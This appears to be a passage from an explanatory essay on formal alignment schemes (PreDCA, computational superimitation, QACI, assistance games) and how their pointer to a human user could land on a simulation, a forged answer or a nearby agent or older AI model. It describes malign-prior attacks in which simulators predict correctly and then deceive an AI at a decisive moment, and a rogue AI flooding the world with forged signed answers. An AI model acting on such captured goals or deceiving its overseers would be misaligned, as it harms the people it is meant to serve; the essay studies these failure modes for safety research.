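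This definition runs into trouble when a hypothesis specifies that Alice starts the AI. The counterfactual "Alice doesn't start the AI" then contradicts the hypothesis, and the theory has no clear way to evaluate it. Kosoy suggests also considering vaguer versions of the hypothesis that take only slightly longer to describe. If one of them leaves open whether Alice presses the button, the AI can run the test on that version.

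The original scheme then uses a classifier to sort the precursors into three groups. The classifier should label humans as benign, and animals and earlier AIs that played some part in the AI's history as irrelevant. It should label anything else, such as an alien intelligence simulating the AI's whole world, as malign. The AI discards any hypothesis that contains a malign precursor. In the remaining hypotheses, it infers what the benign precursors want and pursues some combination of their goals.

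The classifier could use a measure of each agent's intelligence, the computing resources available to it, and a rough model of the human brain from neuroscience. Kosoy had no concrete plan for building it and thought it would need contributions from outside computer science.

#### Cones and mutual information

"Every human precursor" is a large group, and the designers may want the AI to serve only Alice. To narrow the group, Kosoy added a test of causal closeness based on two regions of the AI's history. The future cone contains everything that the AI could have influenced since it first ran. The past cone contains everything that could have influenced the AI by some later time t. An agent in both regions has been affected by the AI and has affected it in return before t.

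Say the AI prints its first line at 9:00:00. Alice reads it and types a reply, which arrives at 9:00:05. Someone in another building hears about the line over lunch and sends a message that arrives at 2 p.m. If t is 9:00:05, only Alice lies in both cones. As t increases, more people enter the overlap, so to a first approximation the user is the precursor who enters it first.

"Influence" needs a measure too, because a passing shadow also affects Alice's desk lamp and her camera a little. Kosoy uses mutual information, which is the number of bits that one variable reveals about another:

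I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ].

One agent's influence on another is measured by how much the second agent's observations would reveal about the first agent's actions if the first acted at random. If the AI prints a random character from a set of 256, Alice at the screen sees which one it was and gets 8 bits of information. A colleague across the room who can tell only which half of the set it came from gets 1 bit, and someone who can't see the screen gets none.

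The link is weaker in the other direction because the AI's camera can't pick up every nerve signal from Alice's brain. Kosoy therefore suggests setting t to a value where the designers expect only the user to be in the overlap. The AI then selects the agent that stays in the overlap when the required mutual information is highest.

### From PreDCA to computational superimitation

In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy (2023) presented a revised scheme called Physicalist Superimitation. "Superimitation" means that one agent receives another's policy and pursues the same goals much more effectively. The scheme is part of a research program on the mathematics of agents, and Kosoy calls the description of it informal.

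The revised scheme begins with an "agent detector", a mathematical operation that takes a hypothesis and returns every agent in it, along with each agent's boundary. Kosoy proposes the detector because a human agent's boundary could lie in several places. The inputs and outputs could be light on the retina and muscle movements, electrical signals at the edge of the brain, or signals at the edge of the cortex. Wiring sensors to Alice's muscles wouldn't solve this problem, because the AI might learn a pointer to the sensors. Kosoy doesn't know what boundary the detector would return for a human.

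The detector depends on a measure of how far a policy deserves to be called an agent's. The measure considers every possible combination of a goal and a set of starting beliefs, and gives each combination a score:

score = (bits in the shortest policy that serves the goal at least as well) − (bits needed to describe the goal and beliefs).

A policy's degree of agency is its highest score over all combinations of goal and beliefs. Suppose that one goal and set of beliefs take 20,000 bits to describe, and the shortest policy that serves the goal as well as Alice does takes 90,000 bits (these numbers are invented). This reading of Alice scores 90,000 − 20,000 = 70,000. A rock scores close to zero, because a trivial program would serve any goal as well as the rock does.

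The measure also gives low scores to the odd splits of Armstrong and Mindermann. If the AI supposes that Alice's only goal is to do exactly what she does, describing that goal takes about as many bits as describing her whole policy, so the score is about zero. The reversed reading, on which Alice is excellent at defeating her own goals, does badly because the measure counts only goals that a policy serves. The measure therefore assumes that agents are trying to get what they want, which is the sort of normative assumption Armstrong and Mindermann said an AI would need. Kosoy has not proved that the goal it finds is unique. Her first conjecture to that effect was false as stated, but she thinks other versions might be true.

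Next, the AI has to find its user among the agents. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy imagines an AI that "wakes up in a room with the user". The user sees everything the AI displays, and the AI watches the user through a camera. This creates a short, tight causal loop between them, and the AI has no such loop with any other agent so early in its history. The cones rely on the same idea, but here it replaces most of what the classifier did in PreDCA. The designers would have to make sure the room contained no other agent and choose the threshold for agency carefully.

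The same causal analysis shows when the AI first affects Alice. The AI imitates only Alice as she was before that point, which is meant to remove any reason to change her. Since the framework treats her as a program, her past is supposed to determine how she would act in other situations.

In its simplest version, the full rule for each hypothesis is:

1. Identify all the agents.
2. Identify the user among them.
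3. If there is no user, or more than one, discard the hypothesis.
4. Infer the user's goals.

The AI then chooses the policy with the highest expected value over the remaining hypotheses, judging the outcome under each hypothesis by the goals of the user in that hypothesis.

Step 3 gives a definite answer to Hibbard's question about what to do when a description matches nothing or several things. Suppose hypotheses with exactly one user have 60% of the weight, those with two users have 30%, and those with none have 10% (invented numbers). The AI ignores the last two groups and plans as if it certainly had exactly one user, even though no observation has counted against the discarded hypotheses and one of them might be true. If a colleague sat beside Alice and formed an equally tight loop with the AI, the rule would discard the correct hypothesis, that there are two users.

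The remaining hypotheses can still identify different users. Kosoy therefore sketches an extension in which the AI also infers each possible user's beliefs and finds the policy these users would agree on if they bargained. If they can't agree, the AI uses the policy from the simple version.

#### What is public in 2026

According to two notes added to the 2023 text, Kosoy has since renamed the scheme computational superimitation (COSI) and its underlying theory formal computational realism. Another note describes a seemingly satisfactory solution to the "monotonicity" problem, a strange restriction that the earlier theory placed on which values an agent could have. But Kosoy doesn't appear to have published a formal pointing rule under the new name, so the four informal steps from 2023 remain the best public account of how COSI would find its user.

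In *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, an undated funding application, Kosoy lists herself and Alex Appel as the whole team of the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory, the group behind Physicalist Superimitation. They had spent about $400,000 in the previous year. The application sought money for a third researcher but raised nothing on the platform where it was posted. Kosoy calls Physicalist Superimitation "one candidate approach", and the three areas she names as the group's current focus are general questions about learning, reasoning and interaction between agents, not the problem of identifying a user.

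Kosoy hopes that someone will eventually build a superintelligent AI on COSI or a descendant of it. She wants the theory to be far more developed first, with its assumptions tested mathematically and on scaled-down models. Even then, she would go ahead only if an unaligned superintelligence were about to emerge elsewhere and its developers refused to agree to a pause.

### MetaEthical.AI: the brains are an input

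June Ku's MetaEthical.AI (2019) has the same goal as the schemes above. It is a complete formal definition of what an AI should do, written as program code. But Ku set out to solve problems about meaning and ethics, and simplified everything else by assuming unlimited computing power and a complete causal model of the world, including its adult human brains.

The designers supply a model of Alice's brain, so the program never has to look for her. It first interprets the model by searching for a decision algorithm, made up of beliefs and preferences, whose structure matches the causal processes in the brain. Among the algorithms that match, it favors those that compress the brain's behavior well and represent the person as reasonably rational. It then identifies the higher-level norms by which the person decides what to value, and works out what those norms imply. If there is more than one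 brain, it combines the results.

Only the first of these operations comes close to pointing, and it picks out a mind within a brain that was chosen outside the formula. To use the scheme in a real world that it has to learn about, an AI would need another rule for identifying which parts of its model are the intended brains.

A commenter on *25 min talk on metaethical ai with questions from stuart*, a forum page about a presentation of the scheme, preferred Christiano's 2012 proposal as less committed to any particular theory of ethics. The commenter also doubted that people's fundamental norms determine their moral views, because the social games they are caught up in have a large influence too. The two sides disagree about what to do with a person's mind once the AI has found it, but they could accept the same rule for finding the person.

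### Assistance games: the role comes first

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell introduced the standard assistance game in 2016, under the name cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. It has two players, a human and a robot, who receive the same reward. The reward depends on a quantity θ, which stands for what the human wants. Only the human knows θ, so the robot has to learn about it from what the human does.

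Say the robot thinks it equally likely that Alice wants coffee or tea. She reaches for the coffee tin. The robot believes she would do this 90% of the time if she wanted coffee and 20% of the time if she wanted tea (invented numbers). By Bayes' rule, the probability that she wants coffee rises to

0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) ≈ 82%.

The robot might now fill the kettle, which is useful in either case, or ask her.

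The robot is uncertain only about θ, not about who the human is. The game has a slot for the human's actions, and the designers decide what fills it. In a computer model this takes one line of code, but in a kitchen they have to connect the slot to something physical, such as a camera with software that tracks Alice's hands. The robot treats any action it receives through that connection as a choice by the player whose reward it shares, even if it was a guest who reached for the tin.

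One of Kosoy's early models of superimitation has a similar setup, with the original agent and its imitator acting side by side. But the imitator knows the original's complete policy from the start, while the robot in an assistance game has to learn from one action at a time.

Assistance games are the only one of the five schemes that researchers have turned into working systems. In 2025, for instance, Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant that helps a player build houses in the video game Minecraft. The assistant has to infer which house the player has in mind from the player's moves, but the software identifies which moves are the player's.

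## When the pointer lands on a copy or simulation

A scheme that searches its hypotheses for Alice lacks the built-in connection to her that an assistance game has, and it may find a computation that produces the same data she does. The amount of harm depends on what that computation outputs for questions the data don't cover.

A faithful copy gives the answers Alice would give. A crude model fits her recorded data but answers new questions differently from how she would. In a controlled simulation, an outside operator can change the answers at any time.

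Suppose the designers could ask each of these the 200 questions from the acceptance test. A faithful copy should answer about 12 differently from Alice, the same number she would answer differently if asked again. A crude model might differ on 60 (an invented figure) and fail. A controlled simulation would differ on about 12 and pass, and its operator could then dictate its answer to the one question that decides what the AI does.

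Even a faithful copy is acceptable only as a judge, and only if no stranger runs it, because a stranger could change its answers at any time.

In a dialogue explaining QACI, Leake distinguishes "naive" from "adversarial" mislocations of a file. Naive ones are accidents, such as a matching string that turns up in random matter. Leake hopes that the correct locations will outweigh these accidents. That is plausible for random errors, but crude models of one person may share their errors. If every model leaves out how Alice's judgment changes when she is tired, averaging them won't correct the omission. Adversarial mislocations worry Leake more because they come from someone trying to capture the pointer.

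### Why a simplicity prior might favor simulators

A simulation hypothesis is one in which some other agent computes the AI's surroundings. In 2016 Christiano argued that a simplicity prior could give such hypotheses a great deal of weight, even though they are far-fetched.

His argument is about the Solomonoff prior, an idealized simplicity prior that covers every program that outputs the data. It weights each program by its length and ignores its running time. No computer can calculate this prior exactly, but Sterkenburg (2026) notes that researchers regularly draw on the approach to try to understand modern deep learning.

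Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, explains the argument using a task much like the one in the brain-record scheme, which is to predict what a certain person will type next. Four kinds of program could do this:

- Simulate the person and the room.
- Simulate the whole Earth and find the person's typing in it.
- Simulate the universe from its beginning and find the typing in it.
- Simulate a different universe whose inhabitants are simulating ours, and read the typing from their simulation.

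The universe may have begun in a much simpler state than the Earth is in now, so a program that simulates the whole universe could be shorter than one that simulates only the Earth. But the program must then specify where in the universe the typing occurs, which takes many bits. A program that simulates another universe instead could be shorter overall if that universe has simple laws and its inhabitants store their record of the typing somewhere easy to describe.

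Xu compares this to a programming language in which programmers have to write every letter ten times, except inside quotation marks. The language also has a command that runs quoted text as ordinary code. The shortest way to write almost any program is to put ordinary code in quotation marks and run it with that command, so any safety features the language had would no longer apply.

Intelligent beings in a simple universe could work out that their physics is simple and infer that whatever they write in an easily described place affects the predictions of anyone who uses the prior. If they want something done in our universe, they can simulate it and write down correct predictions for as long as necessary, then write a false one just when someone is about to act on it.

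Xu estimates that such a universe could be described in about 16 bytes, but allows for anything from 10 to 1,000. Programmers have written Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off by simple rules, in as few as 6 bytes. Xu adds 8 bytes for a starting pattern that might lead to intelligent life and 2 for a rule about which cell to read. In comparison, Xu guesses that it takes at least a million bytes to specify that someone is using this version of the prior for this important decision.

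The simulators can also choose their targets. Xu guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion universes use a version of the prior that favors the simulators, and that one decision in a thousand is important. If the simulators ignore everything else, they can concentrate their predictions by a factor of 10⁹ to 10¹², an advantage of about 30 to 40 bits. These figures are speculative, but they show why simulators could outdo a program that doesn't single out important decisions.

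In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (Filan, 2022), Kosoy described another reason a simulation hypothesis can be shorter. The laws of physics describe particles and fields, while an AI receives something like camera pixels, so a hypothesis about the AI's data needs a long "bridge rule" to translate between them. Simulators can write the data into something like the spins of electrons, which takes far fewer bits to describe. If this makes the simulation hypothesis 100 bits shorter, its odds rise by a factor of 2^100, or about 10^30, and the AI becomes practically certain that it is in a simulation.

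A formal pointer would be an attractive target for simulators. Xu discusses Christiano's suggestion that a desperate humanity might use the Solomonoff prior to construct a utility function and let it control the whole future. Because this decision would matter so much to simulators, Xu expects the utility function to represent the values of some simulated universe. It might also give some weight to human values if the simulators had reason to bargain.

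### Ten thousand simulated Alices

A pointer can pick out simulations instead of the real person even when each simulation takes more bits to describe. As an example with invented numbers, suppose the real Alice takes 600 bits to describe, and there are 10,000 distinct simulated Alices that each take 610 bits.

Each simulated Alice has 2^−10, or 1/1024, of the real Alice's weight. Together they have 10,000/1024 ≈ 9.77 times her weight, so their share is

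9.77 / (9.77 + 1) ≈ 91%,

and the real Alice has about 9%. Now the AI asks a question to which she would answer "yes", and every candidate votes by weight.

| What the 10,000 simulated Alices are | Share of the vote for "yes" |
|---|---|
| Faithful copies | 100% |
| Crude models, each wrong 30% of the time, independently | about 73% |
| Controlled simulations whose operators want "no" | about 9% |

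The pointer is mostly on the wrong candidates in every row, but only the controlled simulations change the outcome.

The designers could instead have the AI choose the single heaviest candidate. That would still be Alice, because she outweighs any one simulation by 1024 to 1. Christiano's short summary of the brain-record scheme uses a rule like this, while his original version lets all the programs vote.

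Choosing the heaviest candidate is safer here, but the margin is only 10 bits. If an operator finds a 599-bit description, that candidate has twice Alice's weight. The rule also depends on how the AI counts candidates. If it splits the real Alice's weight equally among 2,048 slightly different descriptions of her brain, each has the weight of a 611-bit description, and any one of the simulated Alices is heavier than each of them.

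Running more simulations doesn't automatically add weight. Specifying one simulation among 10,000 takes about 13.3 bits. If the rest of their description is shared and takes about 597 bits, together they weigh as much as a single 597-bit description. A million simulations with the same shared part would have the same total weight, because specifying each one would take about 20 bits. In this example, the 10,000 simulations outweigh the true description because their shared part is about 3 bits shorter.

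### Objections and replies

Xu argues that a program that predicts correctly and then turns malicious need not be longer than one that only predicts correctly, because nobody has to write the betrayal into it. The program contains only the simple laws of a universe, and that universe's inhabitants plan the betrayal themselves.

Simulators may be unable to control the places in their universe that are easiest to describe, such as a cell in the Game of Life at the first moment, before anyone is alive. But the honest hypothesis also has to specify a place and time that are hard to describe, so the two should be compared by how many bits each needs.

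Simulators with different goals might also cancel one another out. Xu doubts this because weight falls so quickly with program length that one simple universe may dominate. If a hundred universes were equally simple, the simulators in each could act in 1% of cases and not interfere with the others in the rest.

Another proposal is to penalize programs that run for a long time, because simulators have to evolve, master their physics and simulate other universes before they can predict anything. Xu thinks this might help. But in a review of Xu's essay, Kosoy argues that the problem could affect any AI that prefers simple explanations, has hypotheses that refer directly to its own observations, and can reason well about which other universes might contain simulators. A penalty on running time doesn't remove any of these features.

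*Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument?* (nostalgebraist, 2024) raises a more basic objection. Nobody in a computable universe can calculate the Solomonoff prior, so the simulators can't calculate what they are trying to influence. If they simulate someone who uses an approximation of the prior, that approximation must run faster programs first to be useful in practice, and the simulators' own universe is a very slow program. They also have to predict how their output will affect the person using it, so they must simulate a world that contains a simulation of themselves. That simulation always runs more slowly than they do, so they can't learn their next move from it in time.

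One reply is that influence doesn't require a complete simulation. An expert on a government panel of ten can guess how officials decide whom to trust, and exploit that, without simulating the whole government. nostalgebraist answered that rough guesses may not work in a system that refers to itself, where a small error can change the whole outcome. The disagreement is unresolved.

Part of nostalgebraist's objection doesn't apply to a formal pointer. A formal goal can contain the Solomonoff prior in its definition, and the AI then tries to estimate what the exact calculation would give, even if no sensible engineer would make predictions with that prior. The simulators would still have difficulty working out which output would help them.

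In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Wyeth (2025) describes moving from skepticism to partial acceptance of the argument. Solomonoff induction doesn't assume that it is running on a computer inside the world it predicts. The location of its sensors is therefore surprising, since its data could just as well have come from inside a star. A hypothesis in which simulators deliberately chose an important decision-maker explains that location. Wyeth compares this to the argument "I think, therefore God exists."

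But Wyeth says the simulators would need to live in a simple universe that produces intelligent life fairly early, because pointing to a very late moment takes more bits. They would also need a great deal of computing power and would have to care a lot about other universes. They may also have to coordinate with rival simulators whom they can't easily predict. Wyeth concludes that the argument has no obvious logical flaw but that the prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice.'"

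Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, makes the argument without the Solomonoff prior. Humans ask an honest, superintelligent oracle whether their president will be happier in ten years if they fight hostile aliens or if they give in. The oracle reasons that this crucial moment happens once in reality but perhaps millions of times in simulations that take little compute because they contain only the oracle and its observations. It guesses that most simulators have values closer to the aliens' and would arrange for the president to approve of giving in. It therefore predicts that the president will be happier if they give in.

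Matolcsi's remedy is to weigh each possibility by how much depends on it. As an invented example, suppose the oracle gives reality a probability of 0.1%, but a million times as much is at stake there as in a simulation. Reality then counts for 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000, and the simulations count for just under 1.

That works for people who already know what they value. An AI is supposed to learn what is valuable from the formal pointer, so until it has done that, it can't use those values to decide which hypothesis to trust. An operator could also have the simulated Alice say that nothing matters more than what happens inside the simulation.

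LessWrong's index *Malign Prior Arguments*, last updated in February 2026, lists essays on both sides. The argument is still informal, and much of it rests on comparing description lengths that nobody has measured. In the 600-bit example, a change of a few bits reverses the outcome. Confidence in either direction is therefore hard to justify, and a designer who puts a simplicity prior in a goal is relying on the unmeasured lengths being favorable.

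### Fake files in QACI

QACI searches for files, so someone can capture its pointer by putting a matching file in the wrong place. Its signed answers and its closest-in-time rule each guard against a different kind of fake.

Without signatures, the formula would return whatever strings are easiest to find in the future, such as a long row of zeros. The required hash excludes such strings, but not an answer signed by someone other than Alice. Leake points out that an AI launched after the question could fill everything within its reach with correctly signed answers that serve its own goals.

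The closest-in-time rule addresses this because it normally selects the earliest match. If Alice signs her answer on Tuesday and an AI covers the planet with rival answers ten years later, a program pair that can read both will select Alice's answer.

Some fakes would still get through:

- **An AI that starts during the interval.** Leake suggests giving Alice about a week to answer. If someone launches a hostile AI on Monday, it can sign an answer before she does. Leake lists this as an unsolved problem.
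- **An earlier forgery.** The rule favors early matches, so it gives no protection against someone who produced the designers' data and question file before the designers did. Leake worries about alien superintelligences that generate files from quantum randomness. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, such a generator produces every possible file in some branch of reality. The branch with Alice's exact file would have a tiny weight, but so would Alice's own branch if she created her file in the same way. Leake asks for help from people who know more physics.
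- **A complete simulation of Earth.** This would contain the designers' data, Alice, her question and her computer, all in the right order. The simulated computer would calculate the hash, and the operator could change the answer just before the simulated Alice signed it.

QACI's penalty on computing steps doesn't exclude the complete simulation either, because the simulators' universe does the computing and the formula's programs only have to read the result. The data collections that Leake and Persson place around the question make a partial forgery harder, but a complete simulation would include them too. Leake hopes that the people who answer QACI's questions will work out a decision theory that copes with adversarial fakes.

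### Can a simulator become the user?

PreDCA originally relied on a classifier to recognize simulators and discard their hypotheses. Martín Soto, who wrote a critique of the scheme, doubted that a model of human thinking could be precise enough to tell them from humans, since simulators can make themselves resemble humans as closely as they need to. Kosoy replied in 2022 that the classifier no longer seemed necessary, because the AI could identify its user by the tight causal loop between the user and itself.

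Soto then asked whether a simulator could form an even tighter loop. The simulator could read the AI's output before the simulated Alice does, perhaps by slowing the simulation down, and respond through tiny changes in what the AI perceives. Kosoy proposed counting every agent within a certain threshold as a user and discarding any hypothesis that doesn't have exactly one user.

Suppose, for illustration, that the threshold is ten seconds, Alice's loop takes five, and the simulator's takes a thousandth of a second. Both count as users, so the AI discards the hypothesis. If this ruled out all 10,000 simulations in the earlier example, the real Alice's share would rise from 9% to 100%.

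Soto next suggested that the simulator might push Alice outside the threshold and become the only user. Kosoy said this was impossible because a simulation has to match everything the AI sees, or the AI's observations will refute it. The AI sees Alice reply after five seconds, so the simulation has to compute the AI responding to Alice responding to the AI. The simulator therefore can't weaken the feedback loop between Alice and the AI.

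Soto pointed out that the AI doesn't observe every detail, and that a simulator might introduce small delays in Alice's brain. Kosoy replied that a small delay would leave her inside the threshold. With the numbers above, she would still count as a user if her loop took 5.2 seconds.

Kosoy was more concerned about a coarse simulation of Alice, which might produce the right replies at the right time without containing anything detailed enough for the AI to recognize as an agent. The simulation's operator would then be the only agent inside the threshold, and the hypothesis would pass with the operator as its only user. In a vote, such a crude simulation would only have added noise, but here it could make the pointer identify the wrong person.

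Kosoy suggested that the AI might need a definition of a "coarse-grained agent", so that a roughly simulated Alice could still count as a candidate. Or anything that behaves enough like her might turn out to be an actual agent with similar goals, in which case the existing rule would work. Kosoy thought the answer would require more mathematics.

#### The agreement conjecture

Kosoy's theory, infra-Bayesian physicalism, also tries to remove the simplicity advantage that leads an AI to favor hypotheses in which it is being simulated. Each hypothesis describes the universe from outside, and the AI looks for places where its own code is running. It therefore doesn't need a long rule to translate physics into camera pixels, so simulators gain no advantage by offering a shorter rule.

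Kosoy hopes this will lead to a version of Aumann's agreement theorem. The original theorem says that if two people start with the same prior, and each knows the other's probability for something, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on, then the two probabilities must be equal. An AI and a human who each describe the world from their own viewpoint don't really share a prior, so the AI may conclude that it is in a simulation while Alice, with the same evidence, does not.

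The agreement conjecture is that two physicalist agents in the same universe would come to compatible beliefs if each could see what the other saw, neither had a privileged position, and they started from similar priors. The informal argument is that a simulation detailed enough to fool the AI forever must also contain a detailed version of Alice, who would then have as much reason as the AI to believe in the simulation. If the conjecture is true, the AI will settle on hypotheses that contain Alice as its user.

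Kosoy told Filan that this was a conjecture, and it remains unproved. The theorem might also require the two agents to have similar goals. That would be circular, since the AI is supposed to get its goals from Alice after it has found her. A coarse simulation of Alice could be another exception.

Soto doubted that any procedure could exclude every attack from such a vast space of hypotheses. Kosoy compared the problem to cryptography, where protocols can resist all attacks of a certain kind even though the number of possible attacks is enormous. The comparison shows that a proof is conceivable, but cryptographers define an attacker precisely, while the exact assumptions of the agreement conjecture are still unsettled.

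A proof would also not solve Matolcsi's problem. An AI and a human could agree that they are probably in a simulation and still make a terrible decision in the real world, because they gave too little weight to the higher stakes there.

### How the error would show

A crude model is the easiest to detect. The designers can have the AI predict Alice's answers to new questions and then ask her. If the predictions differ from her answers more than her own answers vary when she is asked again, something is wrong with the model, the pointer or both.

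A faithful copy would pass this test. People might notice the mistake only when the AI tried to benefit the copy, for example by protecting the distant computer that runs it while neglecting Alice's health.

A controlled simulation would match the AI's observations for as long as its operator wanted. In Kosoy's example, the simulators make the AI predict that something wonderful will happen if it replaces itself with a different program, and something horrible if it doesn't. The AI replaces itself and nothing wonderful happens. That refutes the simulation hypothesis, but the new program is already in charge. Filan adds that the simulators could threaten a disaster if the AI ever departs from a certain policy. The AI then never departs from it, so it never finds out that the threat was empty.

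Repeated experience could help if the AI survived several important decisions. Suppose a simulation hypothesis gives a 50% chance of a visible intervention at each one. After ten decisions without an intervention, its weight relative to the ordinary hypothesis has fallen by a factor of 1024. Wyeth makes a similar point but notes that the learning could take many years. Wei Dai, whose reply to an earlier post Wyeth quotes, argues that simulators could stop each simulation after intervening and start a new one from a history without interventions, in which case the simulations' combined weight would not fall at all.

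If people can inspect the AI's reasons before it acts, they may still notice the error in time. Two strong signs would be an unusual plan that makes sense only if the laws of physics change on a particular date, and a high probability on hypotheses in which someone else is simulating the AI's surroundings. People would see neither sign if the AI reported only that it had found one user.

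## When the pointer lands on someone nearby

An AI that reports exactly one user may have found a real person but the wrong one. PreDCA and its successor select the agent causally closest to the AI, meaning the one that sees the AI's output and affects the AI in return soonest or most fully. This rule identifies the user only by causal position, so it can select someone other than Alice. She fits the description when she sits at the keyboard, but so does a colleague who borrows it, an engineer who watches the logs and can restart the system, or an intruder with remote access.

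An intruder would have to act early, though, because the rule uses only the AI's early history to identify the user. Someone who breaks in a week after launch is too late. Someone who only reads the output doesn't qualify either, because the loop has to run in both directions. This helps designers, who have only a short period to guard. But the engineers and colleagues most likely to be close to the AI during that period are allowed to be there.

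### Eight random bits

To apply PreDCA's measure of influence, suppose the AI displays eight random bits and three agents can see them (all the numbers are invented):

- Alice reads all eight after 0.3 seconds.
- Her colleague has a worse view but is faster, and reads six after 0.2 seconds.
- An older AI model that helped build the system now monitors its output, and reads all eight after 0.01 seconds.

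The mutual information is 6 bits for the colleague and 8 bits each for Alice and the older model. We assume for now that all three are precursors and reply at once, and that the AI receives every reply in full.

Kosoy has suggested choosing the nearest agent or the one with the most mutual information by a certain time, or requiring that exactly one agent pass a threshold.

| Rule | All three present | Without the older model |
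|---|---|---|
| Nearest | Older model | Colleague |
| Most information within 1 second | Tie between Alice and the older model | Alice |
| At least 7 bits within 1 second | Alice and the older model, so discard | Alice |
| At least 5 bits within 1 second | All three, so discard | Alice and the colleague, so discard |
| At least 7 bits within 0.1 seconds | Older model | Nobody, so discard |

No other threshold would help Alice when all three are present, because the older model reads as much as she does and reads it sooner. It passes every minimum and time limit that she passes. The designers could require a delay of at least 0.1 seconds, which would exclude the model in this example, but a program can pass that test by waiting.

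Without the older model, the result depends on small details. If Alice misreads one bit in twenty at random, the mutual information falls to about 0.71 bits per displayed bit, or 5.7 bits in total. The colleague has six clear bits, so he now wins under "most information".

The replies can also skew the scores. Suppose each agent responds with eight random bits of its own. The AI's camera recovers only five of Alice's, but all eight of the older model's arrive because it sends text. If both directions have to meet the minimum, the weaker one determines the score, so Alice's drops to 5 and the model's stays at 8. A measure like this favors software over people because software is easier for the AI to observe.

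### Two people at one screen

Suppose there is no older model, and the colleague moves his chair so that he too can read all eight bits. Both people now pass the threshold, so the AI discards the true hypothesis because it contains two users. It then has to plan with false hypotheses that contain only one user.

Suppose the true hypothesis has 99.9% of the weight. Another 0.04% goes to the hypothesis that Alice is an agent but her colleague's replies come from something too simple to count as one. The last 0.06% goes to the hypothesis that only the colleague is an agent. Once the AI drops the true hypothesis, the colleague has 60% of the remaining weight and Alice has 40%. The split depends on which person is easier to replace with a crude imitation, which has nothing to do with whom the AI should serve.

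This is an inference from the written rule, and Kosoy doesn't state it. Because the AI has already removed the true hypothesis, evidence can only shift weight among the false ones. A crude imitation of a colleague should soon say something he wouldn't, which would count against that hypothesis but wouldn't restore the true one. If evidence refuted all the false hypotheses, the AI would have no user and no goal.

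The original PreDCA avoids this problem by combining the goals of all the human precursors, but it then serves many people besides Alice. In the later scheme, Kosoy assumes a single user for simplicity and leaves groups as an exercise for the reader. In a footnote to *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy speculates that the exercise may be unnecessary, because the AI could arrange cooperation among all the agents that could affect the creation of this AI or similar ones, which would give Alice a share, though perhaps a small one.

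For now, the designers' main protection is to control who and what is in the room. Kosoy warns that another agent there would risk "the AI version of 'The Fly'", a reference to the films in which a scientist enters a teleporter with an unnoticed fly and comes out part insect. The other agent could be a person behind a door or an AI assistant on Alice's phone.

### Older AI models in the AI's history

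The precursor test excludes agents that the AI creates later. Without it, Kosoy notes, the AI could create a new agent and make that its nominal user. But the test doesn't exclude agents that came before the AI. An older model that wrote part of the AI's code could have written code that didn't run, and a model that checked the final build could have rejected it. Each is a precursor because it could have prevented the AI from running, as could the person who pressed the start button.

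AI agents already help shape one another. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent called Doug that had learned, with human help, to download research papers. When the researchers prompted it, Doug taught the skill to another agent, Mira. Mira's computer was set up differently, so the two agents had to work out together why the first instructions failed.

Whether that makes Doug a precursor of Mira depends on what counts as Mira. The agent was running before the lesson, so Doug didn't bring it into existence. But if "Mira" means the program plus everything it has since learned, Doug could have prevented that exact program from running. A formula based on precursors has to specify where the AI's own code ends, which affects how many older models pass the test.

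The pointer could wrongly identify a precursor model as the user if that model stays connected to the finished AI, perhaps as a monitor or debugging tool. A model that wrote some code and was then switched off doesn't pose this risk, because it has no causal loop with the finished AI. The most awkward case may be a model that transcribes Alice's speech, because everything she says then reaches the AI through that model.

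In the eight-bit example, the nearest precursor was the older model, so only PreDCA's classifier could stop the AI from adopting that model's goals. The classifier should label the older model irrelevant. If it labels the model benign, the AI treats the model as one of the people it should help, and if it labels the model malign, the AI discards the true hypothesis. The classifier could also mistake a simulator for an earlier AI, and the AI would then keep a hypothesis it should have discarded.

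These errors become more likely as more models contribute. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that twenty AI models helped build the system and the classifier has a 95% chance of labeling each one correctly, independently of the others. The chance that it labels all twenty correctly is 0.95^20, or about 36%.

Some of the tools Kosoy proposes for the classifier look weak here. Intelligence is a poor way to tell humans from AI models when those models can do skilled engineering work. The rough brain model can't be just a test for neurons, because Alice counts as a program whatever hardware that program runs on. It has to detect humanlike computation, which language models may also perform because companies train them on human writing.

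Kosoy also suggested using whatever people know about other AIs, which looks more promising. A laboratory has the exact code of the models it used and could give the AI a list of programs that must never count as users. Such a list would fit naturally into Kosoy's framework. However, the list would cover only the models the laboratory knew about, and the AI would still have to recognize modified versions of them.

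The revised scheme relies much less on a classifier, so it depends more on keeping older models out of the room. Its threshold for agency can exclude a lamp or a thermostat, but it can't exclude a model that scores higher than Alice without also excluding her.

### When someone else types the answer

QACI can make a similar mistake even though it doesn't measure closeness, because its signature doesn't show who wrote an answer. Leake and Persson's *formalizing the qaci alignment formal goal* defines the signature so that signing an answer takes only the question file and the hashing program, which anyone at Alice's computer may have. If a colleague sits at her desk during lunch, reads the question and stores a correctly signed answer, the formula accepts it.

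The preference for early matches could make this worse. A match's weight is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the time since the question. Suppose the colleague stores his answer after one hour and Alice stores hers after twenty. If the two files are otherwise equally easy to find, his has about 400 times (20²) the weight of hers. For the same reason, an early draft that Alice signed by accident would outweigh her considered answer.

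Watching Alice during the real interval wouldn't rule this out. The answers that guide the AI come from counterfactual intervals, in which the file contains a different question, and someone else may end up answering it. In Leake's first outline of QACI, the real question is a large random text, which Alice might look at alone for a day. If the file instead asked her to score every action available to a powerful AI, she might go to a colleague for help.

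Help from someone else doesn't always mean the pointer has identified the wrong person. If Alice dictates and her colleague types, the answer is still hers. The acceptance test also allows arguments with people she chose, and Leake's outline mentions that several people might work together. But the formula can't distinguish these cases from one where a colleague ignores Alice and writes whatever he likes.

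A locked room protects QACI surprisingly well. If the designers lock the door before the question exists, the door is also locked at the start of every counterfactual interval. The protection lasts unless Alice opens the door because of something in the new question.

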